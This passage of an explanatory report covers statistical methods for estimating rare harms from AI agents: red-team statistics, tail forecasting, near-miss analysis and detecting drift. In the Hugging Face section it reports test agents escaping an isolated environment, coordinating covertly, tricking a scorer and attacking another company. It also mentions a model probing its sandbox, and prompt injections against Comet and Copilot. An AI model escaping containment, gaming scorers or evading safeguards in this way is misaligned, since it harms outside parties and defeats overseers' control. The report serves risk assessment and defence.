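A clean run of 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The factor a company needs depends on the stakes. The last column applies if releasing an unsafe agent would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the two rates seemed equally likely before the test.

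The calculation assumes the trials are approximately independent, but red-team prompts often aren't. Suppose the support agent's red team writes 500 messages, 25 variations on each of 20 templates, and that results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard correction that Kaur describes as a rough approximation, the 500 messages carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. If none of the 500 succeeded, the upper bound would be about 2% instead of 0.6%.

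The problem is greater when an attacker adapts. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the agent's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, though that trial can still be strong evidence. If the expert would break 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 1/9, which is far stronger evidence than 520 fixed prompts. If the expert would break 85% of safe agents instead of 10%, the ratio is only 2/3. To estimate how often the expert breaks unsafe agents, the company could have the expert attack an agent that is known to follow planted instructions. The rate for safe agents is harder to measure because it requires an agent that is known to be safe.

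Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its formulas are elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check them. But the harm rates are assumptions, so a company can't use the paper to determine which row of the table applies to its own agent.

### Forecasting from how close the tests came to failure

The methods so far treat all clean trials alike, but some trials come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. Their method has four steps.

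1. **Measure each query's elicitation probability.** This is the probability, p, that the model shows the harmful behaviour in response to that particular query. It can be one in a million for a query that has never caused a failure.
2. **Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).** The score rises with p. On this scale, the highest scores in a test tend to follow a simple pattern.
3. **Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.** The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
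4. **Extend the line.** To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, the company finds the score that the line gives for a share of 1 in 100,000 and converts it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, once a threshold is high enough, the logarithm of the share of values above it falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises.

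Suppose the support agent's company estimates from its tests that −ln p is 13.8 for the worst of 100 planted messages and 9.2 for the worst of 1,000. A straight line in the score means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in messages, in this case by a third.

| Messages | −ln p of the worst message | Score | p of the worst message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.62 | 1 in a million |
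| 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If the company sent each of the 1,000 test messages once, it would almost certainly see no failure, and it could conclude from the rule of three only that the average failure rate is below 0.3%. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 messages would succeed 1.7% of the time, so an attacker who found it and sent it fifty times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

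The 1.7% applies only to that message. If all 100,000 messages arrived once each, the chance of at least one success would be about 12%, assuming the line holds throughout the tail. Most of that risk comes from messages other than the worst one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

### Measuring very small probabilities

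The first step is the hardest for an agent. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. For the support agent, the equivalent might be a call to the mail tool with the attacker's address. But the agent could make that call after many different sequences of searches and reasoning, and the company would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

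In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model's response is harmful. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sample responses from it, and weight each response by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the unsafe version. If 40% of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the original is 4,000 times less likely to write each of those, the original's rate of harmful responses is 0.4 / 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities about this small from 500 samples.

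Angell and colleagues also show that testing one response per query can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one planted message is weak evidence that a paraphrase of it would also have a low probability.

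Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering, and they leave agents to future work.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

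They also forecast how often a model would choose harmful actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when the tests had produced no harmful choice, which is the case that matters here. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model may not take the action it selected when it has real tools. The models, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are also several generations old.

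The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the system receives in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that a forecast can be too low when the sample misses a rare kind of query. They gave eleven newer open models real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

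In another of their experiments, users tried to extract a secret password from a model. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not be used to predict the results of the optimised ones. The support agent's company would have the same problem if its red team wrote only clumsy messages and one real attacker in 300 wrote a well-disguised one.

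Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment, but they tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also tested it on a very simple agent, a small network that crosses a grid while avoiding traps. There seem to be no published tests of these forecasts on language-model agents that call tools. Until there are, a company could use the forecasts to decide which messages to investigate, but not to set a limit on its risk.

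### Learning from near misses

A near miss also shows how close a system came to harm, and it comes from real use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyses near misses at power plants through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

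When an event at a nuclear plant does no serious damage, analysts use a risk model of the plant to calculate how likely the event was to end in damage to the reactor core. They set the probability of failure to 1 for whatever failed and keep the usual probability for everything else. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that the resulting conditional probability of core damage lets them rank events.

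The programme also covers faults that no emergency exposed. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An increase of at least 1 in a million makes the fault a precursor, and an increase of at least 1 in 1,000 makes it a significant one. In October 2024, for instance, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open from the control room. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) puts the increase at 3 in a million. An earlier NRC summary lists 138 precursors in a decade, and the last significant one it mentions dates from 2002.

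The support agent's company can do the same with planted messages. Suppose its log of 500,000 runs contains 100 planted messages and no leaks. As before, the filter misses 40% of harmful emails, and the reviewer misses half of those that get past the filter.

| How far the event went | Events | Chance of a leak from that point | Expected loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the message | 92 | 1.6% | $640 |
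| The agent tried to send the data, and the filter stopped it | 5 | 20% | $8,000 |
| The filter missed the email, and the reviewer stopped it | 3 | 50% | $20,000 |

The absence of leaks alone implies only that the leak rate is below 6 per million runs. The company can estimate the rate itself from the near misses. Three emails got past the filter, and each had a 50% chance of getting past the reviewer too, so the company should have expected 1.5 leaks, or 3 per million runs. The reviewer had only a 1 in 8 chance of stopping all three.

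The company should pick one stage and count every event that reached it. All 100 messages at 1.6% give 1.6 expected leaks, and so do all 8 attempts at 20%. Adding up the whole table would give about 4, which is too high because the table scores each event by the furthest point it reached. That raises the score of events that went further without lowering the score of events that stopped earlier.

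The last safeguard still needs to be tested even when there are near misses to learn from. The estimate of 1.5 leaks depends on the reviewer's miss rate, and three catches in a row are weak evidence of that rate. If the true rate were 10%, the company should have expected only 0.3 leaks.

### What a precursor programme for agents would need

A company would need a risk model whose steps match events in the log. It would also need a record of the order in which the safeguards acted, because an email that got past the filter before the reviewer caught it came closer to leaking than one the filter caught.

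The programme should include periods when a safeguard was not working, even if nobody attacked, because they add risk that a count of actual leaks would not show. The NRC's precursors for 2024, for example, include faults in emergency diesel generators at several plants. Suppose the support agent's mail filter fails for three days, during which the agent completes about 8,200 runs. With only the reviewer left, the miss rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which adds 0.04 expected leaks, or about $1,600.

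Most companies would see too few near misses to learn much on their own. The nuclear programme's main aim, according to the National Academy of Engineering, is to assess the risk from all operating plants together. An equivalent programme for agents would need many companies to report near misses in a common format, along with the total number of runs. They would also have to describe their safeguards, since the same planted message might have a 1% chance of causing a leak at one company and a 50% chance at another.

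Companies have reasons not to share these reports, which would reveal their weaknesses to customers and attackers. The conditional probabilities would also be less stable than those for a power plant, because after the reviewer stops an attacker's email, the attacker may try again with a better-disguised one.

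## How is risk estimated for a kind of action the agent has never taken?

Suppose the company gives its support agent a new tool that merges two customer records, for people who have registered twice. The agent has never merged records, so the company has no failures, near misses or clean trials to count, and it can't rule out any failure rate. An agent can also take a new kind of action without a new tool, by using an old tool in a new way or combining several. The company can estimate fairly well how often new kinds of action occur, but it is much harder to estimate how much harm they do.

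### How much is unseen

Besides the support agent, the company has several other agents, and together they make 50,000 tool calls a day. An analyst sorts a log of 200,000 calls into types and finds 340 types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate uses this number to estimate the chance that the next call is of a type not in the log:

Chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all calls = 340 / 200,000 = 0.17%

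That is about 85 calls a day.

This works because a call's type would have been new, had that call come last, only if no other call in the log has the same type. That is true of 340 of the 200,000 calls, so a randomly chosen call would have had a 0.17% chance of being new if it had come last. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* credits Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good with inventing the method and connects it with their work on the Enigma cipher. Good's 1953 paper, which Barakat quotes in *Towards the absence of bugs*, applied it to the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species.

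Animals come in species, but someone has to decide what counts as a type of action. The same log can give very different answers:

| What counts as a type | Types seen once | Chance that the next call is new |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 0 | 0% |
| The tool, the kind of data, and whether the target is inside the company | 340 | 0.17% |
| The tool and its full arguments | 190,000 | 95% |

The middle definition is the most useful because it separates calls that differ in risk without making almost every call unique. But the estimate still doesn't measure harm. All 85 new calls a day might be harmless, and merging the wrong two records is the same type of call as merging the right two.

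The company can still use the number to plan. If a person needs three minutes to check a call, checking all 85 takes just over four hours a day, so the company could require approval for every call of a new type.

### What software testers have learned about the estimate

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see whether it fails. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species, with parts of the program's code as the species. If testing has found no bug, the chance that the next input will trigger one is called the residual risk. It can't exceed the chance of finding a new species, so testers can use the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound. For an agent, the bound holds only if every new kind of harm would count as a new type of action.

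Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the estimate can be far too high when new things appear together. In their example, four pieces of code have each been reached by only one of 99 test inputs, so the estimate is 4%. The next input enters a long, rarely used branch and reaches over a thousand new pieces at once. The estimate jumps to 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code that no other input reached, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the standard estimate's.

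The company can do the same by counting runs instead of calls. If the 200,000 calls came from 20,000 runs, and the 340 one-off types all occurred in 60 of those runs, about 0.3% of runs contain a new type of call. At 5,000 runs a day, that is 15 unusual runs with five or six new calls each. Someone should read each of these runs as a whole.

The estimate can also be too low. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they go. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk in this case. A tester who relied on them might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk. Attackers learn in a similar way, and so can an agent that keeps looking for another route after a safeguard blocks it.

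*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The company's estimate of 0.17% likewise covers the agents and attackers in its log and may not hold for a more capable model or a more determined attacker.

### Carrying over scores from similar actions

The company could estimate the harm from a new action by starting from similar actions. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a framework that does this with stored risk scores. A language model scores an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and the framework converts the weighted average to a scale of 0 to 100. In the paper's sample settings, the software approves actions that score below 30, adds safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and asks a person about those above 60.

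AURA stores each scored action and compares new actions with the stored ones. If a new action matches exactly, AURA reuses the score. If the match is close, AURA recalculates only the parts of the score where the context differs. If nothing is close enough, a language model or a person scores the action from scratch. AURA might therefore have no stored score to reuse for the merge tool.

In Satta Chiris and Mishra's one sample case, an agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent first asks the user to confirm the email address. They report no test of whether the scores predict harm, and they describe generalising the memory to novel tasks as an open challenge.

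Averaging can also hide the feature that matters most. Suppose a merge scores 1 on irreversibility and 0.1 on four other dimensions, all with equal weight. The average is 28 out of 100, low enough for automatic approval under the sample settings. AURA also measures how concentrated the risk is, which would be 72 out of 100 here, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing such cases.

If the risk model is split into factors, the company can carry over each factor separately to the new kind of action. The agent's closest known mistake is attaching the wrong customer's records to an email, which causes 3 leaks per million runs.

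| Factor | Sending the wrong records | Merging the wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: two customers look alike | 1 run in 100 | Every merge, since duplicates look alike |
| The agent picks the wrong record | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000, carried over |
| The safeguards miss the mistake | 60% | 100%, if nobody checks merges |
| Expected harmful outcomes | 3 per million runs | 500 per million merges |

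Using the overall rate of 3 per million would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 160. The estimate of 1 in 2,000 is still a guess about a different task, so the company should give it little weight. With a prior of Beta(1, 1,999), finding 5 wrong merges among the first 1,000 would raise the estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500.

### Which differences matter

Someone has to judge which differences between two actions matter. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from AURA despite its name, provides some evidence. The researchers rewrote 157 records of agents doing ordinary tasks that involved some unintended risk, changing one of six features at a time: the intensity of the harm, the number of people or things affected, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can intervene before the action takes effect, and whether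 someone can undo it. Twenty models then had to choose the next step in each of the resulting 1,249 test cases.

When the chance to intervene was removed, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases (52%) in which they had acted safely in the original scenario. When more people or things were affected, they acted unsafely in 14 of 78 such cases (18%). Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same scenario twice, but chance alone would probably not produce such a large gap between the two rates.

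In one of their examples, models at first held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outsider, but shared the same data once the user had approved it in advance and was no longer available. With no reviewer for the merge tool, nobody catches the wrong merges, and the agent may also become less careful, so even the 1 in 2,000 may be too low.

The risk also depends on whether the agent has a safe way to do what the user wants. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27% to 40% when none did. A company that has tested a tool only on requests the agent can fulfil safely should expect a higher rate of unsafe actions on requests it can't.

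These results are more useful for choosing which features to compare than for adjusting a rate. Shang and colleagues tested only the next step, changed one feature at a time and left out deliberate attacks. Language models judged whether each action was safe, and in a validation sample their judgments matched human annotators' in 66 of 84 cases.

### Simulating the consequences

The company can also get its first real counts for the new action by trying the merge tool on a copy of its customer database. If the agent works through 2,000 pairs of similar records there, the company learns how often the agent merges the wrong ones, how much data each merge overwrites and whether the undo function restores that data.

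Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, used copies in this way to study automatic repairs to a benchmark application of 41 small services. They introduced faults, ran each repair in an isolated copy that they reset afterwards, and recorded whether the system recovered within 60 seconds. This gave them 8,320 records of decisions and their outcomes, including harmful repairs that nobody would want to try on a live system. But the benchmark has no live counterpart, so the experiment doesn't test how closely such a copy matches real use.

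A simulation probably predicts the effect of an action better than it predicts whether the agent will take it. The same command should do the same thing to the same data in the simulation as in the real system, but an agent's behaviour can depend on details of the set-up. OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. A simulation that left these out could therefore overestimate the attempt rate a hundredfold, even if it reproduced every tool perfectly.

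When a system can't be copied, such as another company's payment service, a language model can simulate it by writing a plausible response to each call. Shang and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a test environment that works this way. It can cover tools that the company has not yet built, but its responses depend on the language model's predictions of what would happen. The simulation will therefore probably lack unknown flaws that an exact copy of the software would contain.

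### When predictors disagree

Another approach is to train several predictors on past actions and see whether they agree about a new one. Suppose five predictors estimate the chance that an action will turn out well. For a routine refund they give 92%, 93%, 94%, 95% and 96%, which differ from their mean by about 1 point on average. For a merge they give 15%, 40%, 75%, 88% and 97%, an average difference of 28 points. This disagreement suggests that the training data contains little that resembles a merge, so the company shouldn't treat the mean of 63% as the merge's probability of success.

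Dai and colleagues' repair system uses five predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the data, to estimate whether a repair will succeed, partly succeed or fail. The system also estimates how many services the repair will affect and how likely it is to be reversible. It rejects any repair that falls outside the limit on any of these three measures, so a good score on one can't offset a bad score on another.

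The full system made a harmful or failed repair in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.3% for a fixed list of standard repairs. However, it also passed 36.5% of decisions to a person, while the fixed list passed on none. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, as Dai and colleagues' definition suggests, about 18% of the repairs the system carried out itself were harmful or failed, hardly better than the fixed list. The comparison with other learning methods is fairer because all the methods, including the full system, were adjusted to pass on about 34% of decisions. The full system then made a harmful or failed repair in 11.4% of cases, and the others did so in 13.8% to 14.8%.

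These results don't show how much the disagreement measure contributed. Removing all three limits raised the failure rate to 20.1%, but Dai and colleagues did not report results for removing disagreement alone. In their detailed example, the system rejected a risky restart because it was hard to reverse, not because the predictors disagreed. The system also chose from a fixed set of 12 repairs, so the experiment tested it on new incidents but not on new kinds of action.

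Agreement among predictors is weaker evidence that an estimate is right than disagreement is that it's unreliable. Predictors trained on the same records can make the same mistake, just as two language-model judges can miss the same harmful action. If all past merges involved customers with a single address, five predictors might confidently agree on the risk of a merge involving a customer with two addresses and all be wrong.

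### Limiting the damage without a probability

The company can also set an upper limit on severity without knowing how likely a failure is:

Largest daily loss = actions allowed per day × largest loss per action

If the database accepts at most 50 merges a day from the agent, and no wrong merge can cost more than $2,000, the agent can't do more than $100,000 of damage a day with the tool. Lowering the limit to 10 merges reduces this to $20,000. The limit has to be enforced by the database or another system that the agent can't change, because the agent might not follow an instruction to stay under it.

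The bound is far above the expected loss. With 50 merges a day and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistake, the company should expect to lose at most $50 a day. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the tool's average cost, but it is useful for checking whether the company could survive the worst day.

Reversibility lowers the largest loss per action only for harm that someone notices and can undo. A backup can separate two merged customer records, but a customer who has already seen another customer's address may still remember it. Dai and colleagues give an example of two repairs, restarting a database and clearing a cache, that each have a 70% chance of success. On their scales from 0 to 1, the restart scores 0.70 for how widely its effects spread and 0.25 for reversibility, while clearing the cache scores 0.10 and 0.98. These scores are good for comparing actions, but they aren't strict bounds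 because they come from models trained on past effects. To set a bound, the company needs to know everything an action could affect, including things such actions don't usually affect.

The calculation also assumes that the permissions hold. If the agent can get around the limit of 50 merges, the largest loss depends on what else it can reach, and the company again has to estimate a probability, in this case the probability that the limit fails.

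### Ordinary actions that combine

Scoring actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Suppose the support agent searches for customers, saves the results to a file, puts the file in a shared folder and sends a link to the folder. The agent has done each of these thousands of times. If the four actions score 20, 15, 10 and 25 out of 100, a system that approves everything below 30 will approve them all, even though together they may send the details of every customer in the search to a stranger.

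The formula for risk over many steps doesn't help here, because it treats the steps as independent, and in this example no step is harmful without the others. The company also can't test every sequence, because even 100 types of action allow 100 million sequences of four.

Good–Turing doesn't solve this either, because if an analyst treats each whole run as a type, nearly every long run will be unique and the estimated chance of something new will be close to 100%. A broader type is more useful, such as "customer data that the agent read earlier in the run leaves the company". The company can count such runs in its log, have red teams try to produce them, or block them with a rule based on tracking the data from one step to the next.

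Such a rule still fails if the sequence is spread over several runs. One agent may save the file on Monday and another may share it on Tuesday. To catch this, the company would have to track data and permissions across agents as well as within a run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with its product safeguards switched off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible exercises and were looking for ways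 to trick the automated scorer. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and its data was missing a small part of the activity.

The agents needed the software store to install packages, so using it was an ordinary action. They left messages for one another by creating folders there, which required only minimal permissions. OpenAI concluded that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that people may overlook when they assess each weakness separately.

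Probably no one could have calculated a probability for this event in, say, April. A Good–Turing estimate from earlier logs could have shown how often agents did something new, but not how often new behaviour would lead to an attack. The estimate would probably also have been too low, because agents that share discoveries make new behaviour more common over time. Disagreement among predictors could at most have indicated that the situation was unfamiliar. A severity bound based on permissions would have put the damage outside OpenAI at zero, since the agents were not supposed to reach the internet.

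Multiplying the probabilities of separate factors could also have underestimated the risk. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. If an analyst had given each a 1 in 10 chance and assumed independence, the combined probability would have been 1 in 1,000. But agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to keep searching and to find the messages. If an impossible task made each of the other two factors 50% likely, the combined probability would have been 1 in 40.

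By June, more evidence was available. According to OpenAI, an agent tried and failed to get internet access through the software store on 8 May, and other agents succeeded by 26 May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some could have triggered an earlier response.

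These events were similar enough to the later attack that an analyst could have used their rate to estimate its rate. The analyst could also have set the probability of isolation failing to 1, as is done for a precursor at a nuclear plant, and asked what agents would do next. If OpenAI had tested how readily models compromise infrastructure before the incident instead of after it, the test would have given an attempt rate for an agent working alone. Estimating the chance of a coordinated attack would have required someone to think of testing many agents together, with impossible tasks and the shared store.

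Simulation and transfer from earlier events could have supported a rough probability that an agent would break out. None of the methods could have given a well-founded probability that hundreds of agents would then attack another company together. The attack doesn't establish the rate of such attacks either, because the 700 agents influenced one another, which makes it statistically closer to one event than to 700.

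### A wide prior or a hard limit

One option is to give such events a wide prior. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a serious breakout during a series of tests between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, and treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. The mean probability is about 1.45%, so if a breakout would cost $10 million, the expected loss is about $145,000. The argument for using such a prior is that the developer has to decide how much to spend on isolation anyway, and leaving the event out of the model amounts to setting its probability to zero.

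The opposing view is that such a number means little because it depends almost entirely on the chosen range. Raising the upper end from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 increases the mean from 1.4% to 5.9%. Lowering the bottom end to 1 in a million instead reduces the mean from 1.4% to 0.9%. No data determines where either end should be. Littlewood and Strigini's work on aircraft software gives this view some support, since they showed that a period without failures provides little evidence about very rare ones. On this view, the developer should set hard limits, such as giving the agent no network connection, instead of trying to estimate the probability.

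Hard limits are the better protection when they hold, but the agents got past one through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI now recommends using several independent controls for each security objective and not assuming that any one of them is fully robust. Limits also cost money and make agents less useful, so deciding which are worth having requires at least a rough idea of the probability.

It may not require more than that. A $100,000 control against a $10 million loss is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 percentage point. The wide prior couldn't settle this in April, because the three ranges gave means on both sides of 1%. After agents had reached the internet in May, a figure below 1% would have been hard to defend.

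## How quickly do the estimates go out of date?

The estimate of 3.2 leaks per million runs applies to one version of the support agent, with particular tools, customers, attackers and safeguards. A change in any of these can make the estimate wrong, sometimes overnight, but most changes affect only some of the factors used to calculate it.

| Change | Factors most affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
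| New model version | Attempt rate; miss rate, if the new model finds ways around safeguards | In 2026, an OpenAI model kept looking for a way out of its sandbox where earlier models had given up |
| New tool or permission | Severity and exposure | By early 2026, tools that act on other systems made up 65% of downloads of public agent tools, up from about a quarter |
| Different users and tasks | Exposure | From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest stretches of work by Claude Code nearly doubled in length |
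| Attackers who adapt | Exposure, attempt rate and miss rate | In 2025, instructions hidden in a web page sent Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site |
| Changed safeguard | Miss rate | By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced a costly check on all its traffic with a cheap one that passes suspicious cases on |

AISI tracked tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The number of public tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in a year, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. An average severity based on early 2025 would come mostly from tools that read or analyse data rather than change it. Downloads don't show how often agents call the tools, so a company can't use them to estimate exposure.

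Changes in use are easy to miss because they may not affect the typical run. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, a stretch of work without human input, stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If an agent takes two actions a minute and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the risk in a turn at that percentile rises from about 0.5% to 0.9%.

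This growth was steady across model releases, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Better models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release, so a company that revises its estimates only when the model changes would have missed much of the growth. The newsletter Latent Space reports that the longest turns temporarily got shorter in early 2026, as the number of users suddenly doubled. New users tend to give the agent less freedom, which may explain the dip.

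How attackers adapt is harder to measure. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the Comet case and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email the agent instructions to send out a user's sensitive files. Both products had gone through safety testing. The cases show how an attack can arrive by a route the tests didn't cover, but neither gives a rate.

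Srikumar and Nguyen also describe Anthropic's changed safeguard, which reduced the computation added by its classifiers from 23% to about 1%. A lighter check now runs first, and the heavier analysis runs only on what that check flags. This changes the miss rate, because harmful cases that pass the lighter check are never analyzed further. If the lighter check misses 4% of harmful cases, the heavier analysis misses 5%, and the two fail independently, the combined miss rate is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8%.

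New evidence can also make an estimate out of date. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra did reach that level.

### Letting old evidence fade

To allow for gradual change, a company can give old data less weight each week. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a week and each week's data keeps 90% of its weight into the next. Last week's runs then count as 9,000, those from the week before as 8,100, and so on. However long the agent has been running, the total can't exceed:

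Effective runs = 10,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,000

If no run has ever failed, the upper bound from the rule of three can't fall below 3 in 100,000 (about 1 in 33,000) with discounting. Without discounting, five years of clean runs would lower it to about 1 in 870,000.

A company that wants to show a rate below 1 in a million needs 3 million effective runs. At 10,000 runs a week, data would have to keep 99.67% of its weight from one week to the next, so data from four years ago would count half as much as today's. Hardly any agents in use today are that old. A company with this much traffic has to choose between a very low bound and one that reflects recent conditions.

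Discounting also reduces the weight of past failures. If each result keeps 90% of its weight from one week to the next, a leak from six months ago counts as only 0.06 of a leak. A more cautious company could discount clean runs but keep each failure at full weight until someone has established that its cause is gone, though the resulting risk estimate would be somewhat too high.

The company can choose the discount by trying several values on past data and keeping the one that best predicted the following week's counts. That might work for planted messages, which reach the support agent about four times a week, but it won't work for leaks, which happen about three times a year.

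### Starting again at each release

The company could instead discard its data whenever the model changes. With 10,000 clean runs a week and a release every eight weeks, the bound would be 3 in 10,000 after the first week and 3 in 80,000 just before the next release. Right after that release, when the company knows least about the agent, it would have no bound.

Weekly discounting has the opposite fault of adjusting too slowly after a release. A week after the release, the old version's runs still carry 90% of the weight, and the new version's runs don't reach half until the seventh week. If the new version is much worse, the risk estimate will be too low for most of that time.

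Because the factors are separate, the company can discount only the evidence that the release affects. A new model doesn't change how many attackers write in, so the evidence on exposure can keep its full weight. The company might cut the weight of its evidence on the attempt rate to 20%, which turns Beta(25, 285) into Beta(5, 57). The mean stays at 8.1%, but the 95% interval widens from 5–11% to 3–16%, and a few hundred new tests will then largely determine the estimate. The evidence on the miss rate also needs a discount, because the new model may write emails that are harder to catch.

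### Detecting a change

Discounting older data adjusts the estimates for change but doesn't show when the change happened. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, can detect a change by adding up small excesses over the expected rate that would look like chance in any single month.

The support agent is expected to make about 16 attempts a year to send data to an attacker, or 1.3 a month. Suppose the company wants to know if that rate doubles to 2.7 a month. It picks an allowance between the two rates, here 2. Each month it adds that month's attempts to a running sum and subtracts the allowance, resetting the sum to zero if it goes negative. When the sum reaches 4, someone investigates.

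| Month | Attempts | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 |
| February | 2 | 0 |
| March | 0 | 0 |
| April | 3 | 1 |
| May | 1 | 0 |
| June | 3 | 1 |
| July | 2 | 1 |
| August | 4 | 3 |
| September | 3 | 4 (alarm) |

The 12 attempts from June to September are more than twice the expected 5.3, though no single month is alarming. Even at the normal rate, a month with four or more attempts would occur about once every 21 months.

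A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. The averages below assume that monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events.

| Alarm when the sum reaches | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 months | 3.0 months |
| 3 | 41 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 96 months | 5.7 months |

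If the attempt rate doubles, the company should expect 3.2 extra leaks a year. A threshold of 2 instead of 4 would detect the doubling 2.7 months sooner, preventing about 0.7 leaks and saving about $29,000 each time. It would also cause roughly one more false alarm every 21 months. If an investigation takes a day or two, the lower threshold is clearly better.

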